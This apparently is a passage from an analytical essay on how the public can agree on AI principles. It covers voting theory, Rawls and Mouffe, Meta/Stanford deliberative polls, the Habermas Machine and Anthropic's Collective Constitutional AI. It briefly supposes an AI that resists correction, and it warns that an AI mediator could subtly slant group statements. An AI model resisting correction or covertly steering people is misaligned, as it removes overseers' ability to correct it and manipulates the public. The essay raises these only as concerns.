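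Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, is much more pessimistic about what follows from the same mathematics. He applies Arrow's theorem to the people who rate a model's answers and concludes that no unique voting rule would let them train a model while respecting democratic norms, by which he means treating all raters equally. He recommends that companies disclose the rules they use and build models for particular groups of users instead of one model for everyone.

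The recommendation to disclose is sensible, since the rule can decide the result. But Arrow's theorem doesn't show that equal treatment is impossible, because the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all provide it. The theorem shows that no method can turn every possible set of rankings of three or more options into a coherent group ranking while respecting unanimity, having no dictator and satisfying independence. A similar theorem applies to methods that choose a single winner. Arrow's theorem still allows a fair method that gives up one of these conditions, a clear majority on a particular question, or unanimous agreement. If everyone puts "never help to build a biological weapon" first, every method in the table will put it first too.

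The theorem also assumes that the method uses only people's rankings of the options. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) explains that non-dictatorial methods become possible with richer information that allows comparisons between people, such as how strongly they feel. Arrow, however, thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Ordinary rating data would not be enough either. If each rater makes only one comparison, a developer can't tell whether the public is indifferent between two answers or bitterly split. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell.

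Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about private choices. In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd could read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, and likes that last outcome least. If each may decide whether he himself reads the book, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Every outcome therefore ranks below another, so a society cannot choose any of them while respecting both unanimous preferences and private choice.

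Mishra concludes from this that any model trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem is narrower, showing only that some combinations of preferences make private choice clash with unanimity. In the example, the clash comes from preferences about what somebody else reads. A developer could often avoid it by letting adults adjust their own chatbot and ignoring their wishes about strangers' chatbots. This would work for a preference about swearing but not for questions about poisons, because the people whom a poisoner might harm have a legitimate interest in the answer.

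Building several models has similar limits. Conitzer and colleagues compare it to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up, each party going to its favourite. They add that a national government may need one system for everyone, and that AI systems with different goals might come into conflict. Building several models would also not help anyone who fears that a single badly built system could endanger everyone.

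Choosing at random is another way to resolve a cycle. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat the lottery on average. In the cycle over risky requests, it would refuse, warn and comply a third of the time each. Halpern and colleagues value such lotteries because they preserve disagreement and don't break the cycle at an arbitrary point. But a lottery would be a poor safeguard for dangerous requests. If the model drew again each time, a user who asked three times would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one full answer.

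People may also misreport what they want. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate an answer out of ten. Two give it a 6, and the third, who thinks it deserves a 3, gives it a 0. This lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 that the dishonest rater wanted. The median stays at 6, so using the median would remove the incentive to lie in this case. But in elections with three or more candidates, every reasonable voting rule sometimes lets voters gain by lying. An open consultation on AI principles would give companies and campaigners plenty of reason to misreport their views.

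### Agreeing without a shared morality

All these results concern ways of combining conflicting opinions. Political philosophers have looked instead for principles that people can accept for different reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about UNESCO's discussions of human rights in the late 1940s. When somebody was amazed that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, the supporters replied that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why.

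John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people would always disagree about religion and the good life, and that no state could end this disagreement without oppression. A central idea of the book is that they could still reach an overlapping consensus, in which each person supports the same basic political principles for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Christian might hold that humans must stay in control of AI because God made them responsible for the world, a Kantian because people have a dignity that machines must not override, and a utilitarian because losing control could cause immense suffering. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which people keep only while neither side is strong enough to win. A consensus lasts longer because each side thinks the principles are right.

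Rawls meant this for the foundations of a constitution. Ottonelli and Porello point out that he did not expect public deliberation to create the consensus, and that agreement on constitutional essentials does not prevent cycles over ordinary laws. Similarly, the Christian, the Kantian and the utilitarian could all endorse human control and still belong to three different groups in the dispute over risky requests.

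The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges, and people generally, often agree about a particular case or a narrow rule while disagreeing about, or not discussing, the theory behind it. Ottonelli and Porello give the example of gender quotas, which liberals and several kinds of feminist in many countries have supported in the name of equality, although they mean quite different things by equality. A citizens' assembly could likewise agree that a chatbot must not encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, without deciding whether this is a matter of rights, welfare or professional duty.

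*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) connects Sunstein's account of legal reasoning with attempts to align AI using cases. Caputo compares AI models to judges, since both have to apply rules to situations that the rule-makers didn't foresee, and both can use earlier decisions as a guide. When precedent supports several rulings equally well, he argues, judges turn to considerations such as justice, policy and principle, which an incompletely theorised agreement leaves out. This kind of agreement will therefore be most useful for familiar cases, but advanced AI is likely to produce many unfamiliar ones.

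People can also agree on a fair procedure, as voters do when they obey a government they voted against. The theorems make it harder to say which procedure is fair, but an imperfect one is enough if each side would accept it before knowing who will win. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs are all possibilities.

Two works by the philosopher Iason Gabriel apply these ideas to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to discover the true moral theory and program it into a machine. In his view, even people who were sure they had found the true theory would have no right to impose it on everyone else. He considered three ways to find fair principles. The first was a global overlapping consensus, with human rights as the most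 promising candidate. The second was Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means asking what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The third was social choice, including voting and public discussion.

Each of these approaches would help with a different part of the problem. Human rights already have wide support, but they were written mainly with governments in mind, and a right to life does not settle how much a model should say about poisons. The veil of ignorance addresses self-interest, because a person who might turn out to own an AI company, or to lose a job to its products, has reason to want rules that are tolerable for both. But it is a thought experiment, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about what people behind the veil would choose. Social choice uses people's real opinions, so it runs into the cycles and dilemmas.

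Gabriel and Geoff Keeling put more weight on procedure in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They think two common targets for alignment, doing what the user intends and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance to a system that works in many settings and affects many parties. They also think both targets have the wrong kind of justification, because an AI's conduct must be justifiable to everyone it affects, including people with different values. An assistant that does whatever a landlord intends, for example, may mislead the tenants, who never agreed to it. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that the right target is whatever principles emerge from a fair process. These could differ between settings, so that a medical assistant and a debating partner follow different rules.

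This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows whose values to choose, but somebody must still decide who takes part, what they vote on and how to count the votes. Conitzer and colleagues think social choice theory can help with these decisions, for example by identifying voting rules that near-duplicate options cannot distort. They also suggest treating ethical principles as "voters" that rank a model's possible answers. Another approach, group-aware consensus, gives a statement a high score only when every opinion group tends to agree with it. This method can identify common ground but isn't meant to resolve the remaining disagreements.

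### Who counts as reasonable?

Rawls expected only people with "reasonable" views to join his consensus. Reasonable people, in his sense, are willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them, and they accept that sincere, intelligent people can reach different moral conclusions. Critics reply that this makes the argument circular. If the definition of reasonable already includes a commitment to fairness and tolerance, it is no surprise that reasonable people agree on fair and tolerant principles. Somebody who believes that the state should enforce the true religion, and that AI should help it do so, does not count as reasonable and is left out of the consensus.

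Some defenders of Rawls, such as the philosopher Jonathan Quong, accept much of this. On their view, the theory is meant to show that people who accept equal citizenship can justify laws to one another despite their other differences, which is far from obvious. It was never meant to convert those who reject equal citizenship. The test is also less strict than it sounds, since extreme opinions about technology don't disqualify anyone. A person who wants superintelligence as soon as possible and a person who wants to ban it forever can both pass. Those who fail keep their rights, including the right to argue.

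The reply works better within a liberal democracy than for a global agreement such as the one Landemore proposes, because many governments and people reject parts of what Rawls meant by fair terms. The agreement would not be global if the organisers left them out. Including them may leave much less to agree on, perhaps little beyond not letting AI kill everybody, which would still be worth having but would not amount to a constitution.

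In practice, organisers usually decide whom to invite without applying a philosophical test of reasonableness. The Future of Life Institute, for example, left the AI industry out of its meeting in New Orleans. Random selection is a partial remedy because it admits people the organisers might have thought unreasonable, but the organisers still write the question and choose the experts.

### Does consensus hide conflict?

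The political theorist Chantal Mouffe has a more fundamental objection. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that every consensus is a temporary result of somebody's power and always excludes someone. She thought that when Rawls calls certain views unreasonable, he makes a political decision and presents it as a moral or rational one. The losers then find it hard even to say that they lost, because the decision wasn't presented as a contest. She wanted democracies to keep conflict in the open and to turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who accept each other's right to compete.

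This also applies to AI principles such as "Humanity must remain in control," which seems to have no opponents. In practice, control will belong to particular companies and governments, and a worker whose employer uses AI to monitor her may feel that "humanity" has too much control already. A ceremony where everyone endorses the principle could make her complaint easier to ignore.

One reply to Mouffe is that an agreement doesn't have to hide disagreement. A citizens' assembly can publish a minority report, and a deliberative poll can show how many people remained on each side. Her criticism is much stronger against documents that list only what passed, as the Asilomar principles did. She also accepted that adversaries need some common ground, which for her is a shared commitment to liberty and equality, though they disagree about what these require. That is fairly close to an overlapping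 consensus on abstract principles, although she would expect people never to stop fighting over what the principles mean.

Another reply is that an AI model will respond somehow to a question about poisons, and if the public doesn't agree on how, the developer decides. The conflict then doesn't stay open in any useful sense. Mouffe could answer that a decision everybody recognises as the company's own is easier to oppose than one the public has approved. That is true, and it is a good reason to treat any agreed principles as provisional and set a date for reconsidering them.

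But people can reconsider a principle only if they can still change the systems that follow it. The adversaries Mouffe describes can accept losing because they expect another chance to win, and an AI that resisted correction would take that chance away from all of them. So people who expect to keep disagreeing about everything else share a reason to keep AI systems correctable.

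## Does deliberation bring people closer together on AI?

Discussing AI changes people's opinions and helps undecided people form opinions, but it narrows disagreement much less. In the largest deliberative poll on AI so far, disagreement shrank only slightly more among people who spent a weekend discussing chatbots than among people who answered the same questionnaire twice without the discussion. Software that drafts a statement for a group to endorse has had more success, though people can endorse the same statement and still disagree about the issue.

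### Three ways for opinion to change

Suppose ten people rate a proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Five choose 2 and five choose 8. Discussion could then have any of these effects:

- **The average moves.** Everyone goes up by two points, so the average rises from 5 to 7. The two camps are as far apart as before and still equal in size.
- **The spread narrows.** The opponents go up to 4 and the supporters come down to 6. The camps are much closer, but the average is still 5 and neither side has a majority.
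- **A majority forms.** One opponent switches from 2 to 6. Six of the ten now support the proposal, although the average and the spread have changed little.

Reports on deliberative polls usually give averages and majorities. Anyone hoping for agreement on AI principles also needs to know whether participants' views moved closer together and how large the majority is.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

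In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, to hold a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Each country deliberated separately, so these were in effect four polls. Participants discussed 38 proposals in small video groups, where software managed the speaking queue. A control group of 1,108 people answered both questionnaires but did not deliberate.

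The table shows the percentage of participants who took the stated side before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user (against) | 43 → 57 | 49 → 62 | 36 → 47 | 36 → 52 |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike (for) | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| Make them as humanlike as possible if the user is informed (for) | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
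| Let informed users use chatbots in any way, including for romance (for) | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

The clearest change was on privacy. The average rating for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.7 to 1.1 points in every country, and new majorities against it formed in Brazil, Germany and the United States. After the discussions, at least 78% of participants in each country favoured using past conversations if users know about it and can delete their history. Most of that support existed before the discussions, when at least 67% in each country were in favour.

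Discussion moved Spain and Germany further apart on whether chatbots should be humanlike. The average rating rose in Spain and fell in Germany, so the Spanish average went from 0.4 points below the German one to 0.8 points above it. Majorities in all four countries still accepted humanlike chatbots if the user is informed. People agreed more easily that users should be informed than on what companies should build.

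Participants still disagreed on some questions after deliberation. 64% of Brazilians, but only 42% of Americans, thought users should be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way, whether or not they are informed. In both Spain and the United States, only about 51% of participants supported letting chatbots give potentially offensive answers to informed users, and a third opposed it.

Many of the changes came from people who had not had an opinion. When American participants considered whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role, support for refusing rose from 43% to 58%. Opposition fell by less than three points, while the share answering "do not know" fell by almost 11. Helping people form an opinion is useful, but it is different from persuading opponents. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with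 chatbots rose by 11 points, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The average moved towards acceptance, but supporters and opponents became closer in number, so participants arguably disagreed more than before.

To find out how much of this the event caused, Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. Of about 36 proposals, the difference was statistically significant on seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two in each country. So the event had an effect, but on most proposals it was too small to detect. The German comparison is weaker than the others because participants and controls already differed on 13 proposals before the event.

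### Did the spread narrow?

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used data from the same forum to measure disagreement directly. For each of 44 questions, they calculated the variance, which is based on the squared distance of each person's answer from the average. On the median question, the variance among participants fell by 9.3%, which means the typical distance from the average shrank by about 5%.

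Variance fell by 5.8% among the controls. People who answer the same questions twice tend to give less extreme answers the second time, perhaps because the first questionnaire makes them think. More than half of the narrowing among participants may therefore have been unrelated to the discussion. The forum did have a larger effect on some questions. Disagreement fell by more than 10% on 20 of the 44 questions among participants, compared with six among controls.

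An earlier Meta forum, on the metaverse, had less encouraging results. Disagreement fell by 4.0% among its 6,342 participants in 32 countries, but by 6.8% among the controls. It increased on 28 of 71 questions among participants and on only two among the controls, possibly because discussion can make people realise that they disagree.

Goyal and colleagues also compared every pair of participants to see whether the two kept their order on the scale. If people really reconsider, some of them should change places, whereas their order would stay the same if everyone just drifted towards the middle. On the median question, about 66% of pairs kept their order, compared with 69% among controls. The share was lower than among controls on 41 of the 44 questions.

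They interpret this as a sign that people engaged with the arguments. It might be, but almost a third of the control pairs also changed places without any discussion, so much of the reshuffling is just inconsistency in how people fill in surveys. The extra reshuffling among participants could also have come from each person drifting towards the view of their own small group. Because the groups talked separately, this would make people from different groups change places even if nobody had weighed an argument.

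The researchers' analysis of a third event gives some support to both readings. In 2021, American participants discussed political, climate and economic reform in 116 groups. Opinion in each group tended to move in the direction of the statements people made there, including among members who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples, which suggests that reasons mattered. But it also means that a participant's final opinion partly depended on which group they happened to join. (This part of the study had no control group, and a correlation can't show that the statements caused the shifts.)

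The best-supported benefit of deliberation is that people form opinions. In the chatbot forum, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changed among controls. The variance figures exclude anyone who had no opinion in either survey, so they can't show whether newly decided people took moderate or extreme positions.

### Sponsors, briefings and the missing follow-up

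The briefing materials for Meta's forum gave arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee vetted them. But Meta chose the four countries, and all twelve questions were about how chatbots should behave. None covered whether companies should build more capable AI, how fast, or under whose control. Participants who thought Meta shouldn't make humanlike chatbots at all could give every proposal for them a zero, but unlike a citizens' assembly, they couldn't add proposals of their own.

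Participants also tended to leave these events with a better opinion of AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared ten national samples, from nine countries, across three years of Meta forums. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all ten samples, by 1 to 12 percentage points.

People who learn what AI can do may simply find more uses for it. Or the briefings and experts at an event sponsored by an AI company may make AI look good, even if nobody intends it. Comparing participants with the control groups can't show which explanation is right, because the control groups got neither the briefing nor the discussion. Organisers could add a group that reads the briefing and then answers the questions alone. If its members' opinions moved as much as the participants' did, the briefing would be the cause.

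The samples are also less representative than they look. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed about 16,300 people for the chatbot forum, and a third were interested in taking part. Fewer than four in ten of those invited turned up. Chang and colleagues adjusted the results for characteristics such as age, gender and education, and concluded that they apply to each country's whole population. But this adjustment can't correct for participants' willingness to spend a weekend talking about chatbots.

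We don't know whether the shifts lasted, because participants filled in the second questionnaire at the end of the event, when the arguments were fresh. In the United States, 54% of participants in 2023 had a positive view of AI's effects at the end of the event, while only 38% of a new sample in 2025 had one at the start. This gap suggests that opinion about AI can change a lot in two years, and that principles based on a single weekend could soon be out of date. It doesn't show that the 2023 participants changed their minds again, since the two samples were different people.

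### Agents, glasses and public services

Later forums dealt with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip. In October 2024 Meta and Stanford brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 controls. Participants wanted agents to be open about what they do and to let users choose what they remember, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. (CDDRL is the research centre to which the lab belongs.)

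Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated on AI agents. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal backed the forum. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to this if the user had to approve the final action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), people in both countries preferred agents that adapt to local culture, provided that the agents ask users about their norms instead of guessing from location or language.

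These summaries describe participants' final views. They are evidence that many people in quite different countries favour consent and human approval, but they do not include figures on how far the average view moved or whether the spread of views narrowed. Having six sponsors makes it harder for one company to tailor the agenda to its own product. The sponsors still share an interest in people using agents, and one of the guiding questions, "how should AI agents be used?", assumes that people should use them. Charities and academics, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, which is a better safeguard than leaving this to the companies.

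Another Meta forum in November 2025 was about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The American event had 319 participants, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* announced a separate one with 250 people in India. The Americans' views changed most on who should make the rules at work and at school. Support for leaving the rules to the workplace or school rose from 63% to 80%, and the average rating rose by 1.3 points. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%.

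On another proposal, for glasses that choose what to record but ask permission first, people who had been unsure took sides. Support rose from 41% to 46% and opposition from 29% to 33%, even though the average rating stayed at 5.6.

After deliberation, 64% of the Americans in the forum opposed having no rules for AI glasses in public, but there was no majority for any rule-maker. Only 39% wanted governments to decide how people can use the glasses there, 24% wanted companies to decide, and 20% would leave it to the AI assistant. Meanwhile, 68% thought people should decide for themselves based on social norms, so at least 32% must have held both majority views. Those views aren't strictly inconsistent, because social norms are rules of a kind, but a legislator could use these results to justify either a new law or doing nothing.

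These figures show that averages moved and majorities grew, but the cause is less certain than in the chatbot forum. A control group answered both surveys, but the American report compares it with the participants only at the start. A fifth of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Participants learned more about terminology than about how AI works. The share who could define a "hallucination", a false statement that an AI model generates, rose from 38% to 55%, but only 13% could say what kind of data language models use.

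Stanford's deliberative poll of October 2025 took its agenda from Colorado's AI act rather than from a company. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the act's proposals. The act covered systems that make decisions about people, and the topics included work, health care, housing and the legal responsibilities of developers. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. Stanford's description gives no before-and-after results, so the poll isn't yet evidence for any of the three outcomes. Even with those results, the Colorado sample could give only a rough picture, because a percentage from 52 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of up to 14 points.

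As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), Colorado has since dropped the specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and now relies on its existing discrimination laws. It also no longer requires organisations that use these systems to complete lengthy impact assessments. Detailed proposals make for a better discussion than vague principles, but they go out of date faster.

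In an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, summarised by Stanford CDDRL, participants in a deliberative poll considered whether public services should use AI to decide where to send refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and help with parole decisions. On average, they became more supportive after learning about these cases, and the experiment had a control group, so there is good reason to think that the event caused the change. But the higher average doesn't show that people came closer together, because a determined minority could still think that no machine should help decide whether a prisoner goes free.

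Whether deliberation brings people closer together probably depends on the kind of question. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that deliberative polls can greatly reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic ones tied to people's identities. Many questions about AI still seem to be complex policy questions. If political parties adopt opposing positions on them, deliberation may reduce polarisation less.

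### How the Habermas Machine works

Participants in a deliberative poll never have to agree on a text. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI company, presented a system that helps small groups do this. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion among equals. It works as follows:

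1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model takes all the opinions and drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model, trained on feedback from earlier groups, uses each member's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs and can deal with cycles. It shows the group the drafts that do best.
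5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
6. Each member writes a criticism of the statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft and rank revised versions, and the members vote again.
7. The members choose between the first statement and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. It is deliberation only in a limited sense, because the members respond to a summary of what others think and never talk to each other.

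Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage. Its speed is a larger one, since the system takes seconds and a human mediator takes several minutes. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the statements' popularity. The revised statements also won more approval than the first ones.

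Members' own opinions were less divided afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British public, and on some topics separate groups moved in the same direction. This is better evidence that opinions move closer together than most of the AI forums provide, although the questions were about public policy in general, not AI principles.

Approval of the statement is weaker evidence. The system selects drafts that it predicts people will like, and leaving out whatever the group disagrees about is an easy way to make a draft more popular. A group might endorse "AI companies should be accountable for serious harm" while half its members want prison sentences for executives and the other half want fines. The 90% threshold for the Asilomar principles had a similar effect. A good test would be to give the members a difficult case afterwards and see whether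 they apply their statement in the same way.

Designers also have to decide how much weight the system gives to minority opinions. The system's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minorities more than their share. It is debatable whether this is a flaw, because people who are about to lose a vote often have the most to criticise, and a statement that answers their criticisms may be easier for everyone to accept. Designers can change the balance by choosing another voting rule, but like anyone who organises a vote, they have to choose between imperfect methods.

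Errors in step 3 are harder to defend. If the model misunderstands somebody, perhaps because they write in a dialect or express themselves badly, the simulated election counts a vote they would not have cast, and the drafts they would have preferred may never reach them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, raise the related concern that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in the text language models learn from and in the summaries they write. They still want AI to support deliberation among very large numbers of people, because it can summarise and moderate at little extra cost per person, but they think it should leave the judgments to the participants.

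### Helping people to prepare

AI can also help before a discussion begins. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, including police use of live facial recognition, which is itself a form of AI. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

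The groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions afterward. On an index based on justifying one's views, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus, they scored 0.31 standard deviations above the control group and 0.27 above the people who had reflected alone. The effect was fairly small and was largest in groups whose members disagreed. Participants who used the chatbot also reported more empathy for people on the other side.

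The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds. Those who used it did so after the reflection, while people in the other two conditions did so after the discussion. The index measures how well people argue, so a higher score doesn't show that they ended up closer together. The same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores might be biased toward the style of reasoning it had encouraged. The researchers checked the scores against another model's and, for 108 messages, against human judgment, and found them reliable.

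### Who would take part, and who would trust it?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less interested in joining a discussion when an AI facilitated it instead of a human, and expected the discussion to be worse. They showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts and moderating, and randomly chose for each task whether the description mentioned a human or an AI facilitator.

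The effect was stronger among people who saw AI as risky and weaker among those who saw it as beneficial. This is a more serious problem for AI principles than for most subjects, because the people most worried about AI would be the most likely to stay away, which could bias the result. Landemore's plan for a global constitution is especially vulnerable, since chatbots would collect the public's views for the first draft. However, the respondents in the German study were reacting to a description, and some might have felt differently after trying it. Organisers could offer a version with human facilitators and check whether the two groups hold different views about AI.

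The people who stay away may have good reason to, because a mediator that can summarise an argument can also slant it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. These were tests of open persuasion, which is not the Habermas Machine's purpose. Its users can also vote down a draft they dislike, but they can only vote on the drafts they see. A mediator with a slight bias towards one side could slant those drafts through dozens of small choices about wording and emphasis, and nobody in the group would have an unslanted version to compare them with.

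Opinions can converge because people had a good discussion or because a mediator gradually persuaded everyone of its own view. In both cases, the spread of opinion narrows and a majority forms. *DeliberationBench* offers one way to tell the difference, by comparing the influence of language models with the results of deliberative polls. If people who talk to a model change their minds in similar ways to people who hear balanced arguments from each other, there is less reason to suspect manipulation. However, the comparison is only as good as the polls, and the briefings and sponsors of polls on AI may also have influenced participants.

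Weinberg (2026) concludes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. Governing it is harder when the subject is AI itself, because the companies that build the best mediators have a stake in the answer. Organisers could reduce the risk of bias by giving the same question to several sets of groups, some with human mediators and others with systems from rival developers, and publishing all the statements. If the statements differed according to who built the mediator, the public would know not to rely on them.

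## When AI companies asked the public for principles, how much agreement did they find?

AI companies found a lot of agreement when they asked the public how chatbots should behave. In a 2023 Anthropic exercise, at least 70% of each opinion group agreed with the typical statement. In a 2025 OpenAI study, people's rankings of possible answers matched the company's rules about 80% of the time. But participants mostly judged general statements or single answers. They agreed less when a statement put one value ahead of another, or when an answer involved politics or sex. Company staff decided what to do with the results.

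### How 1,002 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a constitution that its own staff had compiled. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, it tried to find out what the public would write instead. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

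1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region.
2. The organisers posted 21 statements on Polis as examples. Participants voted on these and, after 30 votes, could add their own. Altogether they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements it considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.
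4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by its support in both groups.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.
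6. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same.

The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced many off-topic statements. The filter excluded people who had paid little attention to AI, even though the finished rules would apply to their conversations too.

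Like other Polis votes, Anthropic's exercise involved very little deliberation, although the company's own summary, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes it as online deliberation. The average participant voted on well under a fifth of the statements that passed moderation. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants discuss the statements in future.

### What counted as consensus

The researchers scored the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the agreement rates of all the opinion groups. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

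Score = (share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)

The score is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. The table applies this to four invented statements, with the average calculated for groups of equal size.

| Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Average | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
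| 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.72 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 100% | 72% | 86% | 0.72 | No |
| 99% | 40% | 70% | 0.40 | No |

A statement with 86% support in both groups is included, but one with 100% in one group and 72% in the other is not, although the average is the same. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but only if the software identifies it as a group. With only two groups, a small religious community would probably be counted as part of one of them.

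The actual scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. If both groups accepted a statement at the same rate, a score of 0.70 means that about 84% of each group accepted it. An estimated 72% or more of each group supported every statement that passed, well above a bare majority.

The 0.723 cut-off has no special meaning, however. The researchers wanted to train both models on lists of similar length, so they counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took public statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the cut-off would have been lower. Organisers of another exercise couldn't just copy it either, because the score falls as the number of groups rises. Five groups that each agreed at a rate of 86% would score only 0.47.

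Statements close to the cut-off were also hard to tell apart. Surviving statements received an average of at most about 140 votes each, or 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. An agreement rate of 86% among 70 people has a margin of error of about eight points, so the difference between scores of 0.72 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues also measured polarisation, as one minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. An even split would score 1. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with 80% in favour, 5% against and 15% passing. The low median fits the finding that people mostly agreed, though a statement that nearly everyone rejects also scores low.

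### What missed the cut

More than half of the 275 statements did not qualify. Two of them, both written by the organisers, were opposites. One said the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other said it should put "individual liberty over collective welfare". Neither won enough support across the two groups. Most of the successful principles name something good, such as honesty, without mentioning what to give up for it, whereas agreeing with either of these two meant choosing a priority.

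The organisers had tagged eight of their 21 example statements as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, historical injustices and support for democracy. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the public constitution, compared with at least ten of the other 13. Like the Asilomar principles, the constitution includes only statements that drew broad agreement, so it is poor evidence of how much people agree. The researchers also published the votes on all 275 statements, which are better evidence.

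Some of the principles that passed would be hard for anyone to oppose. For example, the model should choose the response that "has the most good qualities" under one principle and the response that is "most acceptable" under another.

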